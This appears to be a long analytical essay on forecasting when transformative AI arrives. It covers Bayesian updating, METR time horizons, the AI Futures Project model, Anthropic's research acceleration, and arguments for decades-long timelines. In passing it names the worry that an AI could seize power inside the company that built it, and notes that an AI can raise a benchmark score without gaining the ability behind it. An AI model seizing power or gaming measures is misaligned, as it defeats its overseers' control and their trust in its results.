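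Benson-Tilsen has suggested building a forecast from a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes how long a given number of steps will take if each has a constant chance of happening once the previous one is done. This suits his view that AGI needs several more ideas, and the mixture represents his uncertainty about how many. He would then stretch the result to allow for how many people do original AI research in each period.

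Whether such a mixture has two peaks depends on the weights. Suppose each missing idea takes five years on average. If every number of missing ideas from one to ten is equally likely, the probability of arrival stays close to 2% a year for about 25 years and then declines, without ever rising. If instead the number is either two or ten, with equal probability, the forecast has peaks 5 and 45 years away, with a low point after about 25 years. To get the second peak, the forecaster has to rule out the numbers in between, and it is difficult to imagine evidence that two or ten ideas might be missing but not five.

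Benson-Tilsen's own rough estimate was a 3–10% chance of AGI in the first 10 to 15 years and a 40–45% chance in the following 45, with a median around 2075. The probability per year roughly doubles from the first period to the second, so his curve has one broad, late peak rather than two with a gap between them.

In the comments on the debate with Demski, one reader defended a two-peaked forecast, saying that if AGI didn't arrive before 2030, several more steps would probably turn out to be necessary. A sceptic replied that the annual chance should fall gradually as the early hopes fade, because companies take longer than expected to put new resources to use and every new idea leads to smaller ones that take time to work out. The sceptic allowed an exception for someone who has a very specific method in mind and thinks nothing like it will work if it fails.

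In the debate, Demski considers whether present systems have many separate shortcomings that researchers can fix one at a time, or one fundamental fault that needs a new idea. Many small faults would spread the arrival date out smoothly. A single fundamental fault is closer to the sceptic's exception and could leave a long lull, but a second peak would still require some way to estimate when the new idea will arrive.

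### What an uneventful year shows

Under a mixture, each year without transformative AI is evidence against the early scenario, because that scenario made arrival likely by then. Bayes' rule says how much weight it should lose. With equal starting weights, after no arrival by time *t*,

P(early scenario) = *S*₁(*t*) / [*S*₁(*t*) + *S*₂(*t*)]

where *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the probabilities that the early and late scenarios gave to non-arrival by then. In the second example, the early scenario gave non-arrival by the start of 2034 a probability of 15.9%, and the late scenario gave it 98.5%. The early scenario therefore falls from 50% to 15.9 / (15.9 + 98.5), which is about 14%. The same calculation for other years gives:

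| No arrival by the start of | Chance that the early scenario is right | Median arrival date from then | Average remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50% | Late 2035 | 12.5 years |
| 2030 | 46% | Mid-2038 | 10.4 years |
| 2032 | 33% | Early 2043 | 10.6 years |
| 2034 | 14% | Late 2045 | 11.5 years |
| 2036 | 2% | Early 2047 | 11.2 years |

The forecaster learns very little before 2030, since neither scenario made arrival likely by then. She learns the most between 2031 and 2035. The more precisely she dated the early scenario, the sooner she should give up on it if transformative AI hasn't arrived. In the wide version of the example, the early scenario still has a 26% chance of being right at the start of 2034 and 16% at the start of 2036.

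These figures account only for the passage of time. A forecaster in 2034 would also know what AI could do by then. If it were doing nearly all AI research with only light supervision, she might reasonably decide that the early scenario was right about how transformative AI would arrive and slightly wrong about when. If progress had been stuck for three years, 14% would be too high.

An uneventful year can also make the next one more likely to bring arrival, even while it counts against the early scenario. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, explain this with a tourist at a bus stop late in the evening. There is a 60% chance that the buses are still running. If they are, one will come within half an hour and is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals. After *i* intervals without a bus,

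chance that the bus comes at all = 0.6(6 − *i*) / (6 − 0.6*i*)

chance that it comes in the next interval = 0.6 / (6 − 0.6*i*)

After 15 minutes without a bus, the chance that the bus comes at all has fallen from 60% to 43%, but the chance that it comes in the next five minutes has risen from 10% to 14%, so the tourist has more reason to watch the road. After 25 minutes, both chances are 20%.

In the second example, the probability of the early scenario falls from 46% to 33% between the start of 2030 and the start of 2032, while the chance of arrival in the coming year rises from 8% to 13%. A government that relaxed in January 2032 because predictions of early arrival were starting to look wrong would be doing so at the start of the year with the highest chance of arrival so far. After that, the annual chance falls to 2.5% in 2037, then rises again with the late scenario.

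### Why the remaining wait can grow

Each year without transformative AI brings the remaining possible dates one year closer but rules out the dates that have just passed. If those dates carried a lot of probability, the average remaining wait gets longer. In the second example, it rises from 10.3 years at the start of 2031 to 11.6 years at the start of 2035. It then shrinks, because almost all the remaining probability is on the late scenario, and its dates are getting closer.

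The effect is stronger in the first example. In January 2027, the average wait is 23 years and the median is in mid-2037, ten and a half years away. If transformative AI has not arrived by January 2032, the average wait is 33 years and the median is in late 2054, almost 23 years away. Five years of waiting have moved the median back by seventeen years, although the forecaster has not changed the annual chance she assigns to any year.

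In 2027, a forecaster gives a median of 2037. Five years later, transformative AI has not arrived, and she gives 2054. Both dates follow from the same forecast, though the change can look like bad faith from outside. In 2027 she could have published 2054 as the median she would give if transformative AI had not arrived by 2032.

The forecaster expects to change her mind without knowing which way, but she shouldn't expect her estimate to rise or fall on average. In the second example, she starts with a 50% probability on the early scenario. There is a 43% chance that AI arrives before 2034, which would raise that probability to 98%, and a 57% chance that it doesn't, which would lower it to 14%. The average of 98% and 14%, weighted by those chances, is still 50%.

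A forecaster who says "about five years away" every year can also be consistent. If the annual chance is a constant 13%, the median arrival date is always about five years away, however long people have already waited. But the wait should make the forecaster less confident in the 13% figure. Ten years without transformative AI have a 25% probability if the annual chance is 13%, and a 74% probability if it is 3%. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should, after those ten years, think the lower one about three times as likely.

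So a later date alone doesn't show whether a forecaster is being honest about a failed prediction. She is updating properly if she has cut the early scenario's weight by roughly as much as her original forecast implied. But if she has moved its peak a few years later and kept its weight at 50%, she needs new evidence that the scenario was right about everything except the date.

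## The argument that present methods get there within a few years

In November 2026 the forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved their dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world if it couldn't have both. In August Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had given such an AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group now also gives a 35–65% chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028.

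AI company leaders have been making similar claims for longer. Dario Amodei forecast that AI smarter than almost all humans would arrive in 2026 or 2027, so there is still a year for it to come true. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he urged all AI companies to slow down because AI was doing more and more of the work of creating its successors. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

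The argument has two steps. The first is that AI can do increasingly long software tasks and, if the trend continues, will soon do all the coding at AI companies and then the research. The second is that automated research will improve AI fast enough to make up for the slower growth in chips, money and staff that Todd expects from about 2028. Someone who accepts only the first step could expect AI to become excellent at coding and still think it might not transform most of the world soon.

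### How METR measures time horizons

METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures. A simple form of the curve is

chance of success on a task of length *t* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*s*)

where *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *s* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is *h*. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains, and is always much shorter.

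Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes. A curve through those two points has an *s* of about 0.6 and reaches 90% at around 18 minutes, so the model would fail about one in ten tasks that take a person 18 minutes.

The type of task matters too. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026, 50% horizons would be years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He expected 90% horizons to be closer to hours or days.

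METR can no longer measure the best models well, because it has too few tasks that are hard enough for them. Its January 2026 update raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models reached that level in the spring. Adding longer tasks is expensive, since a skilled person must spend days or weeks on each one. In December 2025 Kokotajlo worried that METR would have basically given up by 2027, and that nobody could then tell whether horizons were growing steadily or shooting up towards infinity.

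He also raised two smaller complaints when the AI Futures Project published its model. The people timed on the long tasks tended to be more skilled than those timed on the short ones. The curve-fitting can also give a model a shorter horizon when it gets better at some group of tasks. He doubted that either problem made much difference, and still thought the trend was the best single source of evidence.

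### From a trend to a date

An early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, and the extrapolation can start from the model's release in April 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 645 times that horizon, so reaching it would take 9.3 doublings. METR's long-run doubling time was about seven months, but Kokotajlo and Lifland now put the present one at 4 and 4.5 months respectively. The 9.3 doublings would take just over three years at four months each, and almost five and a half years at seven.

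| 80% horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | August 2029 | March 2028 | October 2027 |
| One working year | September 2031 | May 2029 | May 2028 |
| Three working years | August 2032 | November 2029 | July 2028 |

(Todd put the horizon at about three hours in September. Starting from then would make every date about five months later.)

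The forecaster also has to decide how long a horizon AI needs to take over all coding. In April Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, according to the AI Futures Project. In the table, that change brings the date forward by less than a year, while choosing a doubling time of four months instead of seven brings it forward by more than two years.

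The last column shows superexponential growth, where each doubling takes less time than the one before. With these numbers the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, in August 2029. Kokotajlo's reason for allowing an infinite horizon is that he expects AI eventually to outperform people on software tasks of any length, which a horizon that doubles at a constant rate would never reach. A critic can accept this and still say that nobody knows when the doublings will start to shorten. According to METR's note on its own simpler model, changing the setting for this effect could move the AI Futures Project's date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR didn't endorse so much sensitivity to one of the 33 adjustable numbers in the AI Futures Project's model. Its own model has 8.

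### Inside the AI Futures model

The December 2025 model simulates a leading AI company in three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, and the stage ends with the automated coder. The second ends with the superhuman AI researcher, which also needs what the forecasters call research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In the third, AI improves itself without needing human researchers, reaching TED-AI and then superintelligence. The forecasters define superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

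The main inputs are the computing power for training and experiments, the number of human researchers, and the work that AI contributes. Each forecaster gives a range for every uncertain quantity, such as the present doubling time or how quickly AI's research taste improves. A computer then picks one value from each range, runs the simulation, records when each milestone arrives, and repeats this many times. The forecast is the spread of recorded dates. Some quantities are linked, so in simulations where coding improves quickly, research taste tends to improve quickly too.

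The forecast has a long right tail because the slow possibilities reinforce one another. If the time horizon grows at a steady exponential rate and coding requires a very long horizon, the automated coder doesn't arrive during the present boom. After the boom, computing power and staff grow more slowly in the simulation, so the same progress takes longer. Replacing the superexponential trend with a plain exponential, while keeping Kokotajlo's other December settings, moved the automated coder from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 if the horizon doubled every four months.

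The forecasters are the best-known advocates of early dates, yet they lengthened the tail further by hand. Lifland's simulations gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder and a 90% chance of it by 2062. He moved these dates to mid-2032 and 2085, mostly to allow for errors in the model and for a shortage of training data, which the model leaves out. Kokotajlo kept his median but widened the forecast in both directions, leaving a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

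In April, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his to mid-2030. Kokotajlo relied partly on intuition, since progress in coding agents seemed to him to be leading to an automated coder in 2027 or maybe 2028. Lifland told a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog that his own "vibes" were that it would take longer.

By August the forecasters had become less happy with time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to date the automated coder, one based on AI company revenue and one, their favourite, on how much AI speeds up coding. They call this speedup the uplift, where 2 means twice as fast, and assume that the part above 1 grows exponentially:

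months to the automated coder = *d* · log₂[(*U*\* − 1) / (*U* − 1)]

Here *U* is the uplift today, *U*\* is the uplift an automated coder would give, and *d* is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were *U* = 2, *U*\* = 20 and *d* = 5, which put the arrival of the automated coder in May 2028.

The present uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff put it at 4 on average in an April survey, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029, and 1.04 gives April 2030. A skeptic could accept the formula, the growth rate and the target, and still get a date two years later than Kokotajlo's.

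The growth rate is no more certain. Anthropic's surveys gave an uplift of 1.25 and, seven months later, 4, but these figures aren't directly comparable. As the AI Futures Project notes, the first is the median for some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from another survey. The forecasters partly corrected for such problems by assuming slower growth than the surveys imply.

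All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. He had chosen the settings without calculating the results. But I would give the agreement little weight, because the same people, with the same general view of AI progress, chose the settings for each method, and the forecasters admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming that view.

### What the laboratories measure

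Most of what is known about research automation at Anthropic comes from the company itself. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to ratings by its own models. In informal polls in October, staff using its most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

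METR considered the answers to the October poll very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people answered with little effort and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a review of an Anthropic risk report from February, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions.

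From August to October, an outside team from METR reviewed Anthropic's data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The speedup is 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it.

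This is the best evidence so far that research feedback has begun, but almost nobody can check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details could show other companies how to go faster; ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

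The figure also depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR also says that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

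### Anthropic's claim that the factor was below two

In its public risk report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". This seems to count against the early case, and Anthropic is best placed to know, but according to Brinsa the company was less sure in the private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

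METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Anthropic's claim may still have been literally true in October. If its pace was 1.9 times the old one and AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone had multiplied the pace by about 1.7. For the early case, whether that factor has reached two matters much less than whether it keeps rising and how it would hold up if computing power grew more slowly.

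### Whether feedback can outrun slower inputs

A rough calculation with Todd's figures shows what the 1.7 might mean. Before the acceleration, effective compute grew 12-fold a year, fourfold from training compute and threefold from better algorithms. Suppose progress is proportional to the logarithm of effective compute, as the AI Futures Project assumes. If AI made total progress 1.7 times as fast while compute grew no faster than before, all of the extra progress came from algorithms, which must then be improving about 2.6 times as fast as before:

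1.7 · ln 12 ≈ ln 4 + 2.6 · ln 3

Suppose that compute growth falls to 1.56-fold a year, as in Todd's slowdown. If algorithms keep improving at the new rate, total progress is still about 1.3 times as fast as before AI began to help. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, total progress falls to a little over half the old pace. The case for early arrival therefore depends on AI finding better algorithms without ever-larger experiments, unless AI automates research before the slowdown begins.

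The December model treats the closely related question of whether AI could keep accelerating research through better research taste alone, without extra compute or better coding. Let *b* be the time each doubling of the research speedup takes, divided by the time the previous one took. If *b* is below 1, each doubling is faster than the last, but if it is above 1, each is slower because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them.

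With Lifland's middle settings, *b* was 1.2. If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take 13 years. In the model behind *AI 2027*, *b* was about 0.7, which would shorten the ten doublings to 19 months. The December simulations gave a 38% chance that *b* is below 1 and a 17% chance that it is below 0.7. So the forecasters thought it more likely than not that this kind of feedback would fade without help from other inputs. They still expected fast progress after the automated coder, because compute would keep growing and coding would keep improving. Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow within three years.

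Nobody has measured *b* directly. The project estimated it partly from how quickly AI has passed through the range of human ability on other tasks, which may not resemble choosing research directions.

### The November forecasts

METR's findings surprised the AI Futures Project's own model. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the August version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7 or more in November. *AI 2027* reached that level five months later than Anthropic apparently did, although the scenario had run ahead of events on most other measures. Lifland and his colleagues responded by forecasting the superhuman researcher in several ways:

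| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how automated its research tasks are | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the simulations that match a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The last method gives the earliest date and is the least trustworthy. It keeps only the simulations that match an observation, which is a sound way to update a model if the model is roughly right. Very few simulations matched this observation, and those that did had extreme settings, which then produce extreme forecasts. An observation this unlikely under the model could equally mean that the model is wrong, or that METR's estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues explore several reasons why the model failed, without reaching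 strong conclusions. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later.

The other rows share much of their evidence because they draw on recent progress at Anthropic or on reports from the company and its staff. None of them tests whether Anthropic's benchmark gains carry over to the rest of research.

Others moved their dates after METR's report too, but some moved them less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also warns that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly change the date. That warning applies to every row of the table.

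### What AI does in real work

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks forecasters are extrapolating from the wrong tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares their charts with data from OpenAI and Google on how staff use AI. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real research is messier. Naam finds that the tasks AI can handle in real research are much shorter than the METR trend or *AI 2027* implies. The length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time in OpenAI's internal work also grew far more slowly from June to October than either predicts, so the gap is widening.

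This is a serious objection to the first step of the early case. If horizons on real research tasks are short and growing slowly, the dates in the extrapolation table apply only to AI that passes tests. But four months is a short time to judge a trend from, and Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

Naam's data and METR's finding could both be right. Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, and a company could speed up a lot by giving AI many short, easily checked jobs while people do the messy parts. McCandlish notes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This kind of speedup would level off once AI had taken over all the suitable jobs, because the work could then go only as fast as people did the rest.

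Kokotajlo answers that AI doesn't need every human ability to transform research. He thinks much larger versions of current systems, trained on longer and more varied tasks, could plausibly automate all or almost all of it. Any abilities still missing, such as learning on the job, would follow soon because research would be so much faster. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

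### Results that would confirm or undermine it

A second assessment like METR's would be especially informative. If research feedback is strong, the speedup due to AI should be well above 1.7 by late 2027, even if compute grows no faster. If the speedup is still about 1.7, AI will have given research a one-time boost. Progress would still be faster than before, but there would be little reason to expect it to keep that pace if growth in chips and funding slowed. The comparison would be more convincing with fewer redactions and data from a second company.

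OpenAI's internal data could settle much of Naam's objection. The argument for early arrival holds only if the length of real research tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time starts growing about as fast as METR's time horizon did, or if AI takes over whole projects without that growth. Another year of slow growth would be strong evidence that benchmark trends don't predict when AI will automate research.

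Revenue is a weaker sign, because companies can earn a lot from AI that only assists people. In December 2025 Kokotajlo said he would move his dates earlier if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later if it only doubled. Todd's estimate of 5.5-fold growth this year supports the early case by that test.

These forecasts can be tested at the end of 2027, much sooner than most in this field. If TED-AI hasn't arrived by then, the result would favour a skeptic who gave it a 5% chance over a forecaster who gave it 65% by a factor of 2.7, because the skeptic thought this outcome 95% likely and the forecaster thought it 35% likely. Against a forecaster who gave it 35%, the factor would be only 1.5. The AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so the test wouldn't apply to its forecasts if the companies or governments did what Amodei asked for in September.

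## The argument that it takes decades

A forecaster can accept that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic and still expect transformation to take decades. Some people expect AGI itself to come late because they think present methods lack an ability it needs. Others expect the economy to change slowly, because they think automating it takes far more computing power and data than anyone will have for a long time, or that people and organisations will adapt slowly however good AI gets.

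| Argument | What it delays | What could still come soon |
|---|---|---|
| Present methods lack an ability or idea | AGI itself, and everything that depends on it | AI that outperforms people at mathematics and coding |
| Automation needs enormous compute and real-world data | AI doing all remote work | Fast-growing revenue and the automation of many separate tasks |
| People and organisations adapt slowly | Changes in jobs, productivity and daily life | Very capable AI, including AGI by some definitions |

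Slow adoption is little comfort to someone who worries that AI could seize power from inside the company that built it, because such an AI wouldn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt it.

### Learning on the job

An AI model stops learning when its training ends. It can use what a user tells it during a session but loses it afterwards. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains why training the model a little more each day doesn't fix this. A neural network stores all its knowledge in one set of numbers, its weights, and adjusting them to add something new damages what was already there. Researchers first saw this "catastrophic forgetting" in tiny networks more than 35 years ago.

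Patel thinks this inability to keep learning explains why AI has changed office work so little. By June 2025, when he wrote his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts and choose clips, and he rated them five out of ten. His human editors had become very good by noticing and correcting small mistakes, but with a model he could only write better instructions. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. He thought that if AI progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear.

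Six months later, Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, added an argument based on how AI companies spend their money. They pay for practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, which they wouldn't need if models could soon learn on the job. He also describes a biologist who, as part of her work, had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a particular type of cell. An AI researcher told her he could easily train a model to do that. But her job, like most, has many such tasks, often specific to one workplace, and nobody will build a training programme for each of them. Patel thought human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years.

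Some skills are also hard to practise. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same coding problem at once, but Amazon would block a thousand copies practising on its checkout page, as Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* points out. Companies can get around this by building imitation websites, but they can't build an imitation election or court case. A real one may take months or years to show whether a strategy worked.

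This matters because models need far more practice than people do. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while companies train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions. That is at least 50,000 times as many.

People who expect early arrival often accept that AI lacks this ability but doubt that the lack will hold it back for long. In a comment on the June essay, a co-author of *AI 2027* argued that automated research would speed up progress so much that an advance that feels like it belongs in 2032 would come within the same year. Greenblatt thought the gap was one of degree. People mostly learn at work by noticing what went well or badly, and reinforcement learning could work the same way, although models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt.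 He expected AI to automate AI research before it learned as efficiently as the best people do.

Another reply is that a model could keep six months of work in one very long session, so its weights would never need to change. But models tend to get worse in long sessions, and what one copy learns this way doesn't reach the others.

Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" during 2026, which is easier to check. In late November, Patel still couldn't use the latest models as a video editor. One podcaster's experience is weak evidence, but he applied the same test in 2025.

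### Whether a new idea is needed

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong starting point because learning to predict text doesn't teach a system enough about the physical world to plan in it. He wants researchers to build systems that learn how the world behaves, largely from video and other sensory data.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is less dismissive. He says language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital. He argues that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep learning from its own experience, and he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He has co-founded Oak Lab to build such agents.

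People who are sure that something is missing are often working on it and tend to think they can find it, which complicates the argument for a late arrival. To get from "a new idea is needed" to "it will take decades", a forecaster must also believe that the idea is hard to find or that several are needed. Benson-Tilsen believes both, which is why his median is around 2075, while LeCun's date, as others report it, is about ten years away.

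### What the results in mathematics changed

The strongest new evidence against this part of the case for a late arrival comes from mathematics. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls asking Amodei two years earlier why language models, which know so much about so many fields, didn't connect ideas and make discoveries. This autumn OpenAI said that one of its models had solved in 88 hours a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. It has also released hundreds of other results. These results make it hard to maintain that language models can only repeat what people have written.

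Patel quotes Toby Ord's reply that there is still "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Benson-Tilsen could say the same, since proving a stated conjecture is different from having the idea behind a new kind of AI. Patel agrees about mathematics but thinks AI research is different. AI companies need a training method that works, not a deep theory of why it works, and he thinks AI can find such a method by patiently combining existing ideas. Attention is a central part of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and researchers had worked on it before anyone built a transformer. Douglas thinks they could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

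Earlier in 2026 Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030, and possibly in 2027, even though AI still lacks the ability he considered crucial, which is to learn as a child does. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. But he has changed his mind about whether AI can develop the missing ability itself. In December 2025 he found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without that ability would work out how to build AGI.

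Patel's new argument depends on measures of progress that AI can work towards without supervision. He suggests testing how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Cindy Wu, one of his critics, replies that choosing the measures is most of the work, because an AI can raise a score without gaining the ability behind it. Patel answers that real advances show up on many measures at once, and cites the transformer, which improved translation and later image generation.

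This is a good reply for any ability that a company can test quickly in a data centre. It works less well for learning on the job, because testing what a model has learned about a law firm after six months there takes six months. Testing on new video games may be a reasonable substitute, but nobody has shown that progress on them carries over to office work.

### Compute, data and the whole economy

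In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Ege Erdil (2025) forecast that remote work would be fully automated in about 20 years (his median), with roughly a 30% chance of it happening within ten. His argument doesn't assume that AI still needs an undiscovered idea.

He starts with revenue because he doesn't trust impressions of how intelligent AI seems. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs that people can do from home, and he estimates the worldwide figure at $20 trillion. AI that did all this work should bring in about that much. At the growth rate of the time, the chip designer Nvidia's revenue would have reached $20 trillion in seven or eight years, but he expected growth to slow. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. Since then it has doubled at most twice, after adjusting for inflation.

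AI revenue growth hasn't slowed yet. If the leading AI companies' revenue kept growing at the rate Todd gives, it would reach $20 trillion around the end of 2029. Erdil forecast that the growth rate would fall by about 30% each time revenue doubled. If that slowdown began now, revenue would reach $20 trillion in the early 2040s. So the boom weakens Erdil's argument only slightly if growth is about to slow, but his argument fails if growth continues at the current rate for three more years.

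He also thinks AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains it replaces. He puts a brain at 10^15 operations a second, or about 8 × 10^24 for everyone alive. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could do about 4 × 10^21, one two-thousandth of that. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it will match the human total in 2033, or in late 2037 if growth falls to Todd's 1.56-fold from 2029. Both dates are earlier than Erdil's median, but he treats matching the human total as a rough minimum requirement. The figure for the brain could also easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

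Erdil argues that AI's cost advantage over human workers shrinks as the tasks get harder to automate, so AI may not be much cheaper than a worker as soon as it can do a job, contrary to what many people expect. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at the kind of online research that AI agents do. In early 2025 the AI industry earned only about $10,000 a year for each high-end chip, close to the world's average output per person.

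However, costs fall very quickly once AI can do something. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) reports that OpenAI first passed a hard reasoning test at $4,500 per question, and a year later matched that score at $11 per question. High costs may therefore delay the automation of a job by a year or two after AI becomes able to do it, much less than Erdil's argument needs.

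He disagrees with the early camp mainly about how soon using AI to do AI research would speed up progress. He thinks AI research is about as messy as other remote work, so AI won't automate it much sooner. He also thinks better algorithms depend on ever-larger experiments and real-world data, and that a data centre full of simulated researchers would soon run short of both. Progress would speed up only after AI had automated much of the economy, which could then build more chips.

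The early camp answers that AI research is a narrow field with plenty of quick tests, and that Erdil leaves out AI that thinks much faster and better than any person. If everyone thought fifty times more slowly, technology would presumably advance more slowly too, so minds fifty times faster should speed it up. METR's finding that AI has accelerated progress at Anthropic supports the early camp, but Anthropic's compute was growing throughout, and nobody has observed what happens when AI does the research with a fixed supply of chips.

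Erdil has moved somewhat towards the early camp. In April 2025 he gave about a 10% chance that, within the next decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months without much new compute. In November 2026, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave a 10–20% chance of a similar runaway improvement within three years. The two events aren't identical, but the implied annual chance has risen from about 1% to between 3% and 7%. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, also expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry about as fast as people. He still thinks full automation is more likely than not to take until 2040.

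Faster economic growth may come even later. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil's median forecast for when US growth would exceed 5% a year was about 2055 to 2060.

### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the effects of AI to take decades even if its abilities keep improving quickly. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which changed the world. They consider slow change the median outcome and give no probabilities.

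Narayanan's talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) distinguishes between four stages: improving AI methods, turning them into products, getting people to use the products, and reorganising work around them. In programming, he says, models are improving rapidly, companies have built coding agents on top of them, and programmers have learned to use the agents. But software companies have hardly begun to reorganise, and Narayanan expects that to take decades.

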